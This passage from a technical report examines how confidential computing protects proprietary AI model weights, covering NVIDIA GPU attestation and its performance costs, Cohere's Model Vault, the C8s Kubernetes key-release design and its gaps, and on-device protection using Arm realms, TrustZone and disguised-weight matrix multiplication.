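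A model server depends most on the route used by CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for GPU programs, but they couldn't rate it because parts of its software are closed. Asad and Grunseid provide some evidence about this route. While 8.25 GiB moved from a GPU to the virtual machine, they watched the virtual machine's encryption library decrypt 8.44 GiB, so the bulk data was encrypted on the way. The test can't show whether the closed software protects its keys properly.

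### Attaching an unprotected accelerator

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a weaker option, called bridging, for accelerators that have no protection of their own. The system attaches the accelerator to an enclave on the main processor and treats it as an extension of that enclave. The processor's memory stays protected, but the weights are decrypted in an accelerator that can't enforce the same isolation or attest its own state.

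In a cloud, a developer might rely on the provider to secure the hypervisor, as Anthropic did for its own system. On a customer's server, the developer wants to exclude the administrators, who control the hypervisor and can reach the accelerator's memory. Bridging is therefore unsuitable here, however good the processor's enclave is.

They also describe a stronger design than NVIDIA's, in which the accelerator obtains the data key itself after attestation. Software on the main processor would only pass along encrypted data, so the developer could leave that software out of the trusted computing base for secrecy. NVIDIA's current GPUs can't work this way. Gu and colleagues note that these GPUs need a confidential virtual machine, which sets up the GPU and handles the decrypted weights before sending them on.

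### What has joined the trusted computing base

NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* requires every component that can access unencrypted weights to be inside the attested environment. Each of the following components could expose the weights if it failed.

| Component | Supplier | How a failure could expose the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Processor and its firmware | Intel or AMD | The host reads the virtual machine's memory, or a thief forges its evidence |
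| GPU and its firmware | NVIDIA | The firewall fails, or a thief forges the GPU's evidence |
| Reference values for the GPU | NVIDIA | The verifier accepts flawed or malicious firmware |
| The virtual machine's start-up firmware | Platform operator | Malicious code runs before the operating system, if the policy accepts its measurement |
| Guest operating system and GPU driver | Chosen by the developer | An attacker takes over the virtual machine through a bug |
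| Inference software | Chosen by the developer | The program writes out weights because of a bug or malicious code |
| Attestation and key services | Software provider, key-release authority | The key goes to the wrong program |

The processor encrypts its external memory, but the weights sit unencrypted in GPU memory inside the chip package. Protecting them therefore also depends on the GPU's firewall and the difficulty of opening the package. NVIDIA does not promise protection against sophisticated physical attacks.

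### One operating system replaces another

A confidential virtual machine runs its own operating system, called the guest, which allows it to exclude the host's operating system from the trusted computing base. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes an example with the security company Fortanix in which both are versions of Ubuntu Linux. The trusted computing base still includes an operating system, but it is one chosen by the developer instead of the customer's.

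This is still a large improvement. The customer's administrators can log in to the host and install what they like, but the guest has no remote login. Any change to the guest's kernel, drivers or inference server changes its measurement, so the key service refuses the guest. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* limits the image to the inference server and the few programs it needs to start, attest and report its health, whereas a general-purpose host has to run whatever the customer needs.

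Any enclave can leak the weights through a bug in the code that reads input from the host, and a guest with a full Linux kernel has far more of that code than a small enclave program. The GPU would offer no defence against a compromised guest, because the virtual machine has full control over it. In NVIDIA's example, the GPU driver runs only in the guest, which adds a large, privileged piece of software to the trusted computing base along with the kernel.

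Security updates are the harder problem over time. A small enclave program may rarely change, but a Linux kernel needs regular fixes, and the key-release authority has to approve a new measurement for each one. Until the authority withdraws the old measurement, the model is open to a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack, but withdrawing it before every customer has updated stops the model for the rest.

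NVIDIA leaves hardening the guest to the developer. *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a minimal guest without a normal Linux distribution for NVIDIA's Kubernetes design, and NVIDIA's virtual machine example also allows a minimal guest. A developer with valuable weights should use a minimal guest, because it leaves fewer programs to patch and approve.

### What the protection costs

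NVIDIA advertises inference at up to 98% of unprotected speed. In the test behind that figure, NVIDIA ran Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba, on a server with B300 GPUs and Intel TDX, with confidential mode on and off. It used the SGLang serving software, with changes that reduce the slowdown from the protection. Across 14 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests, confidential mode reduced throughput by 1.0% to 7.5%, averaging 3.9%. NVIDIA also measured the wait for the first token but left it out of the published table.

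NVIDIA sells the GPUs, so measurements by others are more credible here. Wang, Waqas and Smith of Mozilla's subsidiary Anonym tested a single H100 in Google's cloud for *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). With confidential computing on, throughput fell by 15.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model, from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens a second, and by 17.5% for a 30-billion-parameter one, from 994 to 820. Wang and colleagues instead report 17.7% and 21.1%, which are the extra capacity needed to make up the losses. The average wait for the first token rose by 22% and 28%.

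Several differences could explain the gap, including the GPU generation, the models and the software. The delay comes from communication between the processor and GPU, not from the GPU's arithmetic, which Yin and Wang measured at 99.8% of normal speed on a B300. Asad and Grunseid found that each command sent to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. Their simulated step of text generation, with about 181 commands, took 6.4 milliseconds in confidential mode and 2.6 without it. When they recorded all the commands in advance and sent them as one, the step took 2.6 milliseconds in confidential mode and 2.5 without it.

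Model-serving software also tries to copy results out of the GPU while preparing the next step. In confidential mode the copies block each other, so the overlap wastes time. In Yin and Wang's test of a 27-billion-parameter model in vLLM on one B300, confidential mode cut throughput from 4,522 to 3,550 tokens a second. Turning off the overlap with a single setting raised it to 4,104, recovering 57% of the loss. A rewritten loader cut the load time of a 59 GiB model from 287 seconds to 8.4 seconds in the best run.

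With tuned software, Asad and Grunseid measured losses of 1–3% on Blackwell, compared with 30–40% for some standard configurations. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) found that the time between tokens rose by about 1% with tuned software, by about 30% with untuned software under heavy load, and by more than 100% when few requests arrived at once. Training speed fell by 18–32% in their tests and by 10–13% in Asad and Grunseid's.

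These three studies come from Confidential.ai, Phala and Tinfoil, which have a commercial interest in showing that confidential computing causes little slowdown after expert tuning. The low figures are plausible because they are consistent with the measured cause, but a customer shouldn't plan around them without testing its own model. To match 100 unprotected GPUs, a customer would need about 104 protected ones at NVIDIA's average loss and 121 at the larger loss that Wang and colleagues measured. NVIDIA's *Sizing and Performance* gives no figures for the reference architecture and tells customers to measure on their own systems. Tuning also has a security drawback, since a patched model server handles decrypted weights and the developer has to review the patches.

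### Cohere's Model Vault

The same hardware can protect a customer's data from the company that serves the model. The Canadian AI company Cohere launched an encrypted version of its hosted service, Model Vault, on September 16, 2026 (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). Each customer gets a dedicated deployment in a confidential virtual machine with NVIDIA GPUs. The customer's software encrypts each prompt with a key that the enclave generated, so the load balancer and network carry only encrypted text.

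In Cohere's *Security Model*, the service's trusted computing base includes the processor and GPU with their firmware, Intel's attestation service, the process that builds the virtual machine image, the policies and programs that run inside, and the customer's own computer. It excludes Cohere itself, the cloud provider, the Kubernetes software that manages the servers, the load balancer and the network. Cohere acknowledges that some low-level firmware is closed source, so customers can confirm its version but can't inspect it. Cohere also lists side channels, deep physical attacks, and the timing and size of messages as remaining risks.

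NVIDIA's architecture protects the developer's weights from the customer. The developer's key service checks the attestation before releasing anything, and the weights stay secret even if an attacker controls every ordinary computer the customer owns. Cohere's service instead protects the customer's prompts and responses from Cohere and the cloud provider, so the customer's software checks the attestation before sending data. The customer's computer is part of that service's trusted computing base because an attacker who controls it can read the prompts before they are encrypted.

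The change also affects who needs to read the code. A developer that releases weights to its own image already knows what the image contains. Cohere's customers rely on code that Cohere wrote, and they can't determine from a matching measurement whether that code keeps copies of their prompts. Cohere addresses this with reproducible builds and open-source programs that outsiders can audit. But Kerner reported at launch that Cohere had yet to carry out its plan to open-source the full serving stack. Customers have to trust Cohere for any part that neither they nor independent auditors can examine.

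Kerner also found it unclear whether the service verifies the enclave once at start-up or for every request, although a Cohere director said that every response comes with an attestation report. A start-up check could be enough if the software can't change afterwards and the encryption key never leaves the enclave. Customers should confirm that their software checks whether the key belongs to the attested enclave, because otherwise the prompt could go somewhere else even if the report describes a genuine enclave.

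When a company runs a proprietary model on its own servers, the company's data and the developer's code may both need protection, and these aims can conflict. The customer wants to read the code that handles its data, while the developer may want to keep that code secret. NVIDIA suggests that the two sides agree on signed images, permitted network connections and logging rules, and add a source review or an outside audit for sensitive uses. An auditor whom both sides accept could read the code without showing it to the customer. Unlike Cohere's customers, the customer here also owns the network, so it can cut off a virtual machine that tries to send data somewhere unexpected.

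## A distribution service that must prove its own code: the C8s cluster design

A model with many users runs on a cluster of servers, and many companies manage their clusters with Kubernetes, open-source software that assigns programs to machines and restarts them when they fail. Engineers keep their container images in a registry and describe what they want to run. A group of central programs called the control plane then chooses machines and assigns them images to fetch and start. Containers that belong together form a pod and run on the same machine.

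The control plane can normally read every secret that the pods use. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the control plane's database stores passwords and keys unencrypted by default, and anyone who is allowed to create a pod that uses a secret can see the secret's value. Encrypting the database helps if someone steals a disk, but the control plane still handles the decrypted values.

Moving the keys to an outside key service doesn't solve the problem. Confidential AI, in *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, explains that a pod normally identifies itself to such a service with an identity issued by the control plane. A hostile control plane could give the model server's identity to a program that copies the weights. Customers often can't inspect the control plane, because the cloud provider runs it on managed services such as Amazon's EKS and Google's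 GKE.

### What C8s trusts

In *C8s*, Asad, McClurg and Andrade (2026) describe a version of Kubernetes that treats the control plane, the network and storage as hostile. They work at Confidential AI, which built the system and sells services that run on it, so their security claims are a vendor's claims about its own product. The table adapts their list of trusted and untrusted parts.

| Component | Trusted? | Role |
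|---|---|---|
| Processors and GPUs, their firmware and their makers | Yes | Hide memory from the host; sign attestation reports |
| Company that houses the machines | Yes | Keeps people from tampering with the hardware |
| Code measured inside confidential virtual machines | Yes | Handles the decrypted weights |
| Certificate Distribution Service | Yes | Checks attestation, issues certificates, releases keys |
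| Cloud provider's hypervisor | No | Runs the virtual machines |
| Host operating system, start-up firmware and drivers | No | Run the physical servers |
| Network and storage | No | Carry and hold encrypted data |
| Kubernetes control plane | No | Chooses where programs run |
| Administrators with privileged access | No | Maintain the cluster |

A component counts as inside the trust boundary only if it meets three conditions:

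- Somebody can compute a hash of the software it will run.
- It runs in a confidential virtual machine, either as the whole machine or as a container inside one that has already passed attestation.
- A chain of signatures links the hardware to the component's identity, so a remote party can confirm that the environment is genuine and the code is the expected code.

A managed control plane fails the second condition. C8s still uses it to schedule programs, but encrypts everything that passes through it and has software inside the boundary check each container against a signed list. A hostile control plane can still shut the model down, but it can't read the weights or start an unapproved program beside them.

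In a public cloud, the company that houses the machines usually also runs the hypervisor. C8s trusts that company not to probe the memory connections or swap memory modules, but does not trust its software or administrators. This distinction is reasonable for a large cloud because an administrator could misuse a hypervisor remotely on many servers at once, whereas a physical attack requires access to a particular server. It gives no protection if the company itself steals a model, whether by choice or because a government compels it to.

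The distinction no longer holds when a customer runs the cluster in its own building. Confidential AI presents key release as a way to license a model to a customer "for use in their infrastructure" without letting the customer copy it. If the customer also owns the hardware, the protection C8s provides depends on the customer, who is the potential thief, not opening the server.

### How the service releases a model's key

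The Certificate Distribution Service (CDS) decides which pods may join the cluster's encrypted network and which may have a model's key. In the default arrangement, where each pod has its own confidential virtual machine, a new pod gets the key in these steps:

1. The pod asks the CDS for a certificate and attests itself much as in the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design, with a fresh public key and a nonce from the CDS tied to the signed report.
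2. The CDS checks that the signature is valid and the signing key belongs to a genuine chip, that the measurement is on the approved list, that the firmware is recent enough, and that the nonce and public key match.
3. The CDS issues a certificate for the public key. Other pods accept connections only from pods with such a certificate.
4. When the pod requests the model's key, the CDS checks the measurement and firmware, confirms that the container image is approved, and looks up whether this particular key may go to this combination of measurement and image.

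Certificates last for hours and renewing one repeats the checks, so a flawed program removed from the list is cut off from the other pods when its certificate expires. If certificates last six hours and renewals are spread evenly, this takes three hours on average. As on AWS, the operator must also stop the pod to take away its model key.

By default, the CDS never handles the unencrypted model key. The model's owner keeps the key in a separate "deposit service". The CDS forwards the pod's attestation report to this service, which checks the report and encrypts the key to the pod's public key. Some existing key services can't encrypt to an outsider's public key, so Asad and colleagues also offer a mode in which the CDS fetches the key and passes it on, briefly holding it in memory.

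The default is better for weights, but only if the deposit service has its own list of approved programs. Asad and colleagues say that the service verifies the report against the manufacturer's root of trust, which shows that the hardware is genuine but not that the program is safe. Without that list, an attacker who had taken over the CDS could start a weight-copying program on genuine hardware and forward its report, and the deposit service would send that program the key.

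The owner also needs to encrypt the weights before uploading them. C8s offers an easier option, where the owner uploads unencrypted weights and the platform encrypts them on arrival, but that puts the platform's upload system in the trusted computing base.

### An answer to the operating-system objection

The CDS runs in a confidential virtual machine to protect its access control from the host's operating system. The hardware hides the CDS's signing key from the host, and the measured image includes the virtual machine's own operating system. A developer can request a signed report of that image and compare the measurement with the expected value before relying on the service.

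The service still has an operating system. Besides releasing keys, the service acts as a certificate authority, signs the list of approved images, and answers client requests. All of this is much harder to review than the few lines of code needed to check a report and unwrap a key. C8s therefore removes the host's administrators from the trusted computing base but adds a larger program that somebody has to review.

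### Who checks the checker?

The CDS checks every other component, so Asad and colleagues have the cluster's operator check the CDS when a new cluster starts. The operator installs the service, retrieves an attestation report from one copy, and verifies that the hardware is genuine and the measurement matches the expected image. The operator then signs the first list of approved programs and uploads it. One check covers every copy with the same measurement, but each software upgrade requires a new check.

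C8s aims to exclude the operator, so a model's owner should repeat the check. The client software does this when it first connects, by fetching the CDS's report. The documentation for the released software, Confidential AI's *c8s* (2026), recommends running the check continuously because it protects only the people who run it.

In version 0.2.4, released in August 2026, these checks don't protect the cluster until somebody enters the expected measurements. Until then, the encrypted network accepts any attested machine, so an attacker could connect a genuine confidential virtual machine running malicious software. Confidential AI warns users to enter the measurements before using the system in production.

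The cloud operator kvant.cloud runs confidential containers on AMD or Intel processors but runs Trustee, an open-source program that checks attestation and releases keys, on an IBM mainframe-class system with its own memory protection. kvant.cloud argues in *Who verifies the verifier?* (2026) that a verifier is only as secure as the place where it runs. Because the hardware is separate, a flaw in AMD's or Intel's protection wouldn't directly expose Trustee's memory. But an attacker who could forge an AMD or Intel report could still get keys, since Trustee would accept the report as genuine. kvant.cloud explains how Trustee checks workloads but not how a customer could check Trustee, so customers still need a way to attest the IBM machine themselves.

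### Who approves the programs?

Asad and colleagues give two accounts of who signs the list of approved images. In one, only their build system holds the signing key, so the operator can't forge the list. In the other, the operator signs it. The released software follows the second account. Confidential AI has the operator create a signing key and keep the private half on its own computer, and the CDS accepts any change signed with that key.

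An operator who wants the weights could therefore approve a program that copies them, and the CDS would give that program the key if the key's policy also allowed it. The table lists administrators as untrusted, but whoever holds this signing key is part of the trusted computing base.

The CDS publishes the current list and the one before it, so that outsiders can see which rules it is enforcing. A thief could hide an attack with two further updates. Suppose version 5 approves a malicious program, which takes the key within a minute. Version 6 removes the program, and version 7 makes a harmless change. Anyone who checks after that sees only versions 6 and 7, neither of which includes the program. Asad and colleagues propose a permanent public log of every version as future work.

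Other systems handle approval differently. Edgeless Systems' *The Contrast Coordinator* describes a similar service whose configuration names the workload owner's public key, so that only the matching private key can authorise updates. *Dstack* (Zhou, Wang and Yin, 2025) describes a system that publishes the hashes of approved programs through a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that leaves a public record of each change. A public record helps to catch a thief but doesn't prevent the theft, because a model's key can leak in seconds. The owner of a valuable model should hold the approval key itself, or rely on its own list in the deposit service.

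### What is lost if the service fails?

An attacker who steals the CDS's signing key can issue false certificates and impersonate approved pods. Asad and colleagues note that the attacker still couldn't decrypt recorded traffic or read the memory of other confidential machines, because the CDS never has the keys to either. If the CDS passes on model keys unencrypted, an attacker inside it can also read every key it handles until someone notices the intrusion.

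The damage could be greater if the boundary is the whole machine. In that design, a program on each machine checks new containers against a list signed by the CDS. An attacker who had both the signing key and the control plane could sign a false list and start a malicious container on the machine that runs the model. That container would share an operating system kernel with the model's container, so a kernel flaw could expose the decrypted weights even if the deposit service never released the decryption key to the attacker.

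An outage does less harm, because running pods keep working until their certificates expire, though new pods can't join. The paper describes two or more active copies of the CDS, each holding the same signing key in protected memory. If all of them stop at once, the key is lost, and the operator has to check a new CDS and issue new certificates. The released software runs only one copy by default, so a single restart has the same effect. An optional setting lets the service pass its key to an attested successor.

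Keeping a recovery secret outside the cluster avoids the loss but adds the secret's holder to the trusted computing base. Edgeless Systems says that when its Coordinator restarts without its keys, a person supplies a secret seed from which the Coordinator can derive them again. It warns that the workload's owner can also decrypt any data protected with secrets derived from that seed. This is acceptable if the owner is also the model's developer, but not if a customer runs the workload.

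Zhou and colleagues keep the recovery secret inside several enclaves instead. In their simpler version, every server holds a full copy of the root key, so any surviving server can restore the service, but any compromised server exposes the key. Their alternative splits the key so that a set number of servers must cooperate. If each of three servers had an independent 2% chance of compromise per year, the annual probability of a leak would be 5.9% with full copies and 0.12% with a key that needs any two servers. The real advantage is smaller because the servers run the same code, so a single bug could affect all of them.

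### Containers that arrive after the measurement

Checking the CDS and its list does not settle which program a pod is running. The hardware measures a virtual machine's software at launch, but the machine fetches its container images from the registry afterwards. A hostile host could launch a genuine virtual machine with the right measurement and then have it fetch an image that copies the weights. Asad and colleagues call this the image gap and describe three ways to deal with it when each pod has its own virtual machine:

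- **Pinning.** The measured configuration lists the exact hashes of the images that the pod may run. This gives the strongest guarantee, but any change to the list changes the measurement, which somebody then has to approve.
- **Signing.** The measured configuration contains a public key, and the pod runs only images signed with the matching private key. New versions need no new measurement, but old images stay valid, as with signed enclave images on AWS.
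- **Encryption.** The pod can decrypt an image only after attestation. This keeps the image's contents secret, but it doesn't prove which image is running, so it has to accompany one of the other methods.

C8s uses signing by default on platforms shared by several customers, and each customer holds its own key. This works when customers are protecting their own data. When a developer licenses a model to a customer, the developer has to hold the key, because the customer could otherwise sign a program that writes out the weights. Pinning is even safer for a model server that rarely changes.

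Confidential Containers, the open-source project that includes Trustee, can check container images as well as the virtual machine's operating system. kvant.cloud, for example, puts its image-signing rule in a configuration file whose hash appears in the attestation report. Software inside the virtual machine rejects images without an approved signature, and an administrator who loosens the rule changes the report and gets no keys. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack*, say that Confidential Containers attests only the operating system and leaves the container unverified, which is true of the basic measurement but understates what the whole system can verify.

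Slides from the 2025 FOSDEM conference on open-source software describe a different approach, in which the virtual machine keeps a measured log of what it starts. Some hardware has no registers that software can add to after launch, and some log entries are hard to predict, so a verifier may struggle to decide whether a log is acceptable. A rule that refuses unapproved images is easier to verify because it is fixed before anything runs.

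An image that contains an interpreter can still run a malicious command, so Confidential AI also compares each container's command line with the approved list.

The host could also get in through the commands that Kubernetes normally sends to a running container. An administrator can usually open a session inside a container to fix problems, and could use it to read the weights. kvant.cloud's measured configuration blocks these sessions, along with requests to read a container's output or attach storage. It also has to block requests to replace its rules, since a host that could change them could allow all the other requests.

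### A boundary around a machine or around a pod

C8s can run a whole cluster machine in one confidential virtual machine or give each pod its own. The choice determines how much other software can reach the weights.

| | One boundary per machine | One boundary per pod |
|---|---|---|
| Separation between pods | An ordinary operating-system kernel | Hardware |
| What the hardware report covers | The machine's software; other software adds the pod's identity | The pod's own virtual machine |
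| GPU sharing | Several pods can share a GPU | Each pod needs a whole GPU or a whole hardware partition of one |
| Start-up | Seconds | A virtual machine's start-up time as well, or tens of seconds if the cloud has to create one |
| Managed clusters | Only where the provider offers confidential machines | Also on ordinary clusters, using separately rented confidential machines |

When the boundary surrounds the whole machine, all its pods have the same hardware attestation, even if they run different programs. Confidential AI found that relying on this attestation alone would let any pod on an approved machine fetch another pod's secrets, and had to add a separate identity for each workload. The released software now gives a pod a secret only after checking that all the pod's main containers match one approved entry. A set-up container that must finish before the main ones start can therefore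 never receive the secret, and the pod will hang if that container waits for it.

Asad and colleagues warn that a kernel flaw or a bad security setting can let one pod read another's memory, so they recommend giving each customer separate machines. Every container on a shared machine is a possible route to the weights. Removing unnecessary containers from the model's machines protects the weights better than adding more checks on them.

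For small models, GPU sharing often determines whether pods should run together in one confidential virtual machine or be protected separately. A protected GPU belongs to one confidential virtual machine at a time. If each copy of a small model needs a quarter of a GPU, four pods in the same virtual machine can share one GPU, while four separately protected pods need four GPUs or four hardware partitions. The difference disappears for a large model that fills several GPUs, since nothing else would fit on them.

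Start-up time also matters less for large models. Yang and colleagues compared Confidential Containers, which gives each pod its own virtual machine, with their own system, in which pods share one. In tests with a tiny program on Intel hardware, with the images already downloaded, start-up took an average of 8.85 seconds with Confidential Containers and 6.25 seconds with their system. The extra 2.6 seconds is small next to the 14 seconds or more that a 140 GB model takes to reach one GPU over an encrypted connection. The delay would be noticeable for small programs that start and stop constantly, and much longer where the cloud has to create a machine for each pod.

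Yang and colleagues also measured memory use. Each separate virtual machine used about 2,075 MB, while a shared one used a fixed 793 MB plus 2 MB for each extra pod. A server with 64 GB of memory could therefore hold only about 30 separately protected pods. Asad and colleagues reported much lower typical memory use, at a few hundred megabytes per pod. Even 2,075 MB is under 2% of the size of a 140 GB model. Yang and colleagues tested idle programs without GPUs, so their results are weak evidence of how fast a model server would run.

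Yang and colleagues try to give each pod a separate identity while keeping the low overhead of a shared virtual machine. A program inside the virtual machine adds a hash of the pod's full description to each hardware-signed report, so a verifier can tell which pod requested it. This program becomes part of the trusted computing base. They accept that a compromised pod could do more damage than it could in its own virtual machine, and they encrypt each pod's storage and restrict its privileges to limit that damage.

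A boundary around each pod should protect weights better, but the released version of C8s doesn't yet deliver the full benefit because, as Confidential AI acknowledges, the decision to release a secret in this mode depends on an identifier that the untrusted host writes. The company advises users who can't accept that to put the boundary around the machine. For now, a developer using C8s for valuable weights should reserve whole machines for the model.

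GPU protection is also incomplete in the released version. In the paper's design, the CDS verifies the GPU's attestation along with the processor's, but the August 2026 software issues certificates without checking the GPU's. When each pod has its own boundary, the measured software can refuse to start on an unprotected GPU, but a remote developer receives no direct proof from the GPU. Until Confidential AI adds that check, the developer's deposit service should require the GPU's evidence before it releases a key.

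## When the user owns the operating system: models on phones and other devices

A model that runs on a phone, laptop or car works without a network connection and keeps the user's data on the device. This requires the developer to put the weights on hardware that belongs to the user, who controls the operating system, the storage and the network. A company that runs a developer's proprietary model on its own servers has the same control, but it has usually signed a contract and bought GPUs with built-in protection. A phone's owner may be anonymous, and the phone's GPU usually has no such protection.

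*Confidential Deep Learning* (VanNostrand, Kyriazis and colleagues, 2019) described this threat early. It assumed that the owner would copy any part of the model that ever appeared unencrypted in the device's ordinary memory or storage. The owner can also query the model as often as they like, and the developer can't count the queries while the device is offline. With enough answers, the owner can train an imitation. Most designers accept this risk and try to keep the owner from learning anything more than the answers reveal.

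### How the model reaches the device

*Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical download, which works much like key release in a data centre. The device's ordinary software fetches the encrypted weights. Once the device's enclave has attested, the developer's server sends the key directly to the enclave, which decrypts the weights in its own memory. The model then runs without contacting the server again.

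An enclave in a data centre usually has to request the key after every restart, so the developer can refuse the request. The developer can't do this with a phone that works offline unless the key expires, and then a phone that stayed offline too long would lose access to the model.

Every device also receives the same weights, so one owner who extracts them exposes the model on all the others.

### Running the whole model in an Arm realm

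Most phones have Arm processors. Arm's older protection, TrustZone, divides the processor into a normal world, which runs Android or another ordinary operating system, and a secure world, whose memory the normal world can't read. Phone makers use the secure world for small jobs such as protecting cryptographic keys. Running other people's programs there is risky because the secure world can also read the normal world's memory. Attackers have found serious flaws in secure-world software, and vendors have responded by limiting what that software can do. OP-TEE, a widely used open-source operating system for the secure world, has 32 MB of memory by default.

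Arm's newer Confidential Compute Architecture adds realms, which are confidential virtual machines whose memory can be allocated more flexibly. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a realm can hold a whole model. The paper assumes that the device's owner may try to extract the weights and information about the training data, and that an attacker may control the entire normal world.

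Their design trusts two pieces of firmware. The Monitor runs with the highest privilege, can read all memory, and controls which world each piece of memory belongs to. The Realm Management Monitor lets the ordinary hypervisor allocate memory and processor time to a realm but not read what the realm stores, and it produces the attestation report. Abdollahi and colleagues trust both because they are small, and because other researchers have formally verified the second, proving mathematically that its code meets its specification. They don't trust the normal operating system because it is too large to verify and includes third-party code. The hardware also keeps TrustZone's secure world out of the realm's memory, so a flaw in the phone maker's secure-world software doesn't expose the model.

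A third party, called the trusted verifier, supplies the realm's software image, including its operating system. The developer relies on the verifier to keep out code that leaks the model's weights, and the owner relies on it to keep out code that spies on them. Once the realm has attested, the developer sends the model over an encrypted connection.

The image can also limit how many times the model runs. If the realm keeps the count only in its own memory, the owner can reset it by restarting the realm, so the developer would have to keep the count on a server or in storage protected against rollback.

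No chip with realms was available when Abdollahi and colleagues ran their tests, so they used Arm's simulator and counted instructions. They ran eight models in both a realm and an ordinary virtual machine, ranging from a 9 MB image classifier to TinyLlama, a 1.2 GB chatbot. The realm needed 17–22% more instructions per answer. They acknowledge that the simulator doesn't accurately model memory delays, so the slowdown on a real phone could be quite different.

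Starting a realm took 10 to 20 times as many instructions as starting an ordinary virtual machine. For GPT-2, a small language model, starting the realm took 21 billion instructions, compared with 13 billion for one answer. An app would therefore benefit from keeping the realm running, which for GPT-2 would occupy 900 MB of the phone's memory.

In another test, attackers tried to guess whether a particular image was in a model's training data. Those who had the weights guessed correctly more often than those who could only see the model's answers, by an average of 12.4 percentage points for one image classifier and 4.2 for another, or 8.3 overall. But in 3 of the 18 comparisons, the attackers without the weights did better. The test concerns the privacy of training data and doesn't show how hard it is to steal weights from a realm. It also didn't include language models.

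Abdollahi and colleagues exclude physical attacks and side channels from their threat model. This matters more for a phone than for a server in a guarded building, because someone trying to steal the model can take the phone apart.

### A key burned into the chip

Some devices have to start without an internet connection, so they can't request a key after attestation. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case with TrustZone. While setting up the device, the model's distributor burns a secret key into the chip's fuses, which nobody can rewrite and only the secure world can read. The distributor also installs a signed operating system for the secure world. At each start, the device checks the signature on every stage of its software before running that stage.

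The normal operating system later passes an encrypted model to a program in the secure world. That program checks the distributor's signature, derives the decryption key from the key in the fuses, and decrypts and runs the model. An owner who fully controls the normal operating system can copy the encrypted file but can't decrypt it.

The fuses replace the key service, so the distributor decides only once which device may have the model. The trusted computing base also includes the place where the distributor sets up devices, and Vandenberghe and colleagues assume that no attacker interferes there. The distributor can't take the key back. Without a version counter in secure hardware, the owner could roll the model back to an older version.

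They assume that the secure world's own software has no exploitable flaws, a strong assumption given the record that Abdollahi and colleagues describe. TrustZone's advantage is that phones already have it. A developer who uses it should find out what other software the manufacturer has put in the secure world, because a flaw there could expose the model.

The design runs models as WebAssembly, a portable program format, so developers don't have to rewrite them for the secure world. Vandenberghe and colleagues tested it on an NVIDIA Jetson, a small computer used in robots. On a standard set of calculations in the secure world, WebAssembly was 22% slower than ordinary compiled code. MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, took 408 microseconds as WebAssembly in the secure world and 387 as WebAssembly in Linux, a difference of 6%. The protected model took about twice as long as ordinary compiled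 code in Linux, which took 201 microseconds.

They couldn't test a compiled version of that model in the secure world because the 14.9 MB program was too big for OP-TEE to load. Their design also can't use the GPU or more than one processor thread.

### The GPU is outside the enclave

Language models need far more memory than TrustZone usually has. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) put that memory at 16–64 MB in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*. A single matrix in each layer of LLaMA-3 8B, a relatively small language model, takes up 112 MB. A phone can give the secure world more memory, but finding a large enough block is slow. *FlexServe* (2026) reports that reserving 8 GB this way took 6.44 seconds, compared with 0.56 seconds for an ordinary request.

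Speed is a harder problem, because phones run language models on a GPU or a neural processing unit (NPU), a chip designed for neural-network arithmetic, and device enclaves usually can't use either. Realms don't solve this yet. According to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), Arm's standard design protects only what runs on the main processor. Research prototypes have extended it to accelerators. *TZ-LLM* (2025) does something similar with TrustZone, letting the normal and secure worlds take turns using the phone's NPU.

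Another approach leaves the GPU untrusted and keeps only part of the model in the enclave. Early versions protected a few sensitive layers and left the others readable. Abdollahi and colleagues cite research showing that the exposed layers still leak private information, especially when the attacker can compare them with a public model. Later designs disguise all the weights before giving them to the GPU.

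### Multiplying with disguised weights

Most of a language model's arithmetic is multiplying inputs by matrices of weights. Suppose the input x is (5, 6) and the weight matrix W has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). Then xW is (23, 34). The aim is for the GPU to do this multiplication for the enclave without W being revealed to the GPU.

The enclave picks two secret matrices, A with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and B with rows (1, 2) and (1, 3). It uses them as follows:

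| Step | Done by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Disguise the weights as A⁻¹WB | Enclave, once | Rows (−4, −10) and (11, 28) |
| Disguise the input as xA | Enclave | (16, 11) |
| Multiply the disguised input by the disguised weights | GPU | (57, 148) |
| Multiply by B⁻¹ to remove the disguise | Enclave | (23, 34) |

The GPU's result is xA × A⁻¹WB. A and A⁻¹ cancel, leaving xWB, and the enclave removes B.

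The owner can defeat this version by choosing the inputs. If the owner enters (1, 0), the disguised input is (2, 1), which is the first row of A. Entering (0, 1) reveals the second row. To prevent this, the enclave subtracts random noise from each input before disguising it. With noise t = (2, 7), the input (5, 6) becomes (3, −1), and its disguised form is (5, 2). The GPU returns (2, 6). The enclave then adds the effect of the noise, tWB = (55, 142), which gives (57, 148) as before. If the enclave uses new noise for each input, the owner cannot work out A from the disguised inputs.

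But the enclave has saved no work, because multiplying by A and B takes as much arithmetic as multiplying by W, and finding the effect of the noise requires multiplying by W. Each practical scheme needs a way to reduce this arithmetic, and several of those shortcuts have proved insecure.

### Amulet and MirageNet

In Amulet, Mao and colleagues reduce the enclave's work by undoing the disguise only once, at the end of the model. The GPU passes its disguised result straight to the next layer, whose weights the enclave has disguised with a matching matrix. Between matrix multiplications, a neural network applies operations such as replacing negative numbers with zero. These operations don't work on arbitrarily mixed numbers, but they do work on numbers that are only out of order. Amulet temporarily turns the disguise into a secret reordering inside a larger matrix, applies the operation, and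 restores the original disguise. These steps all run on the GPU, and the enclave handles only the model's input and output.

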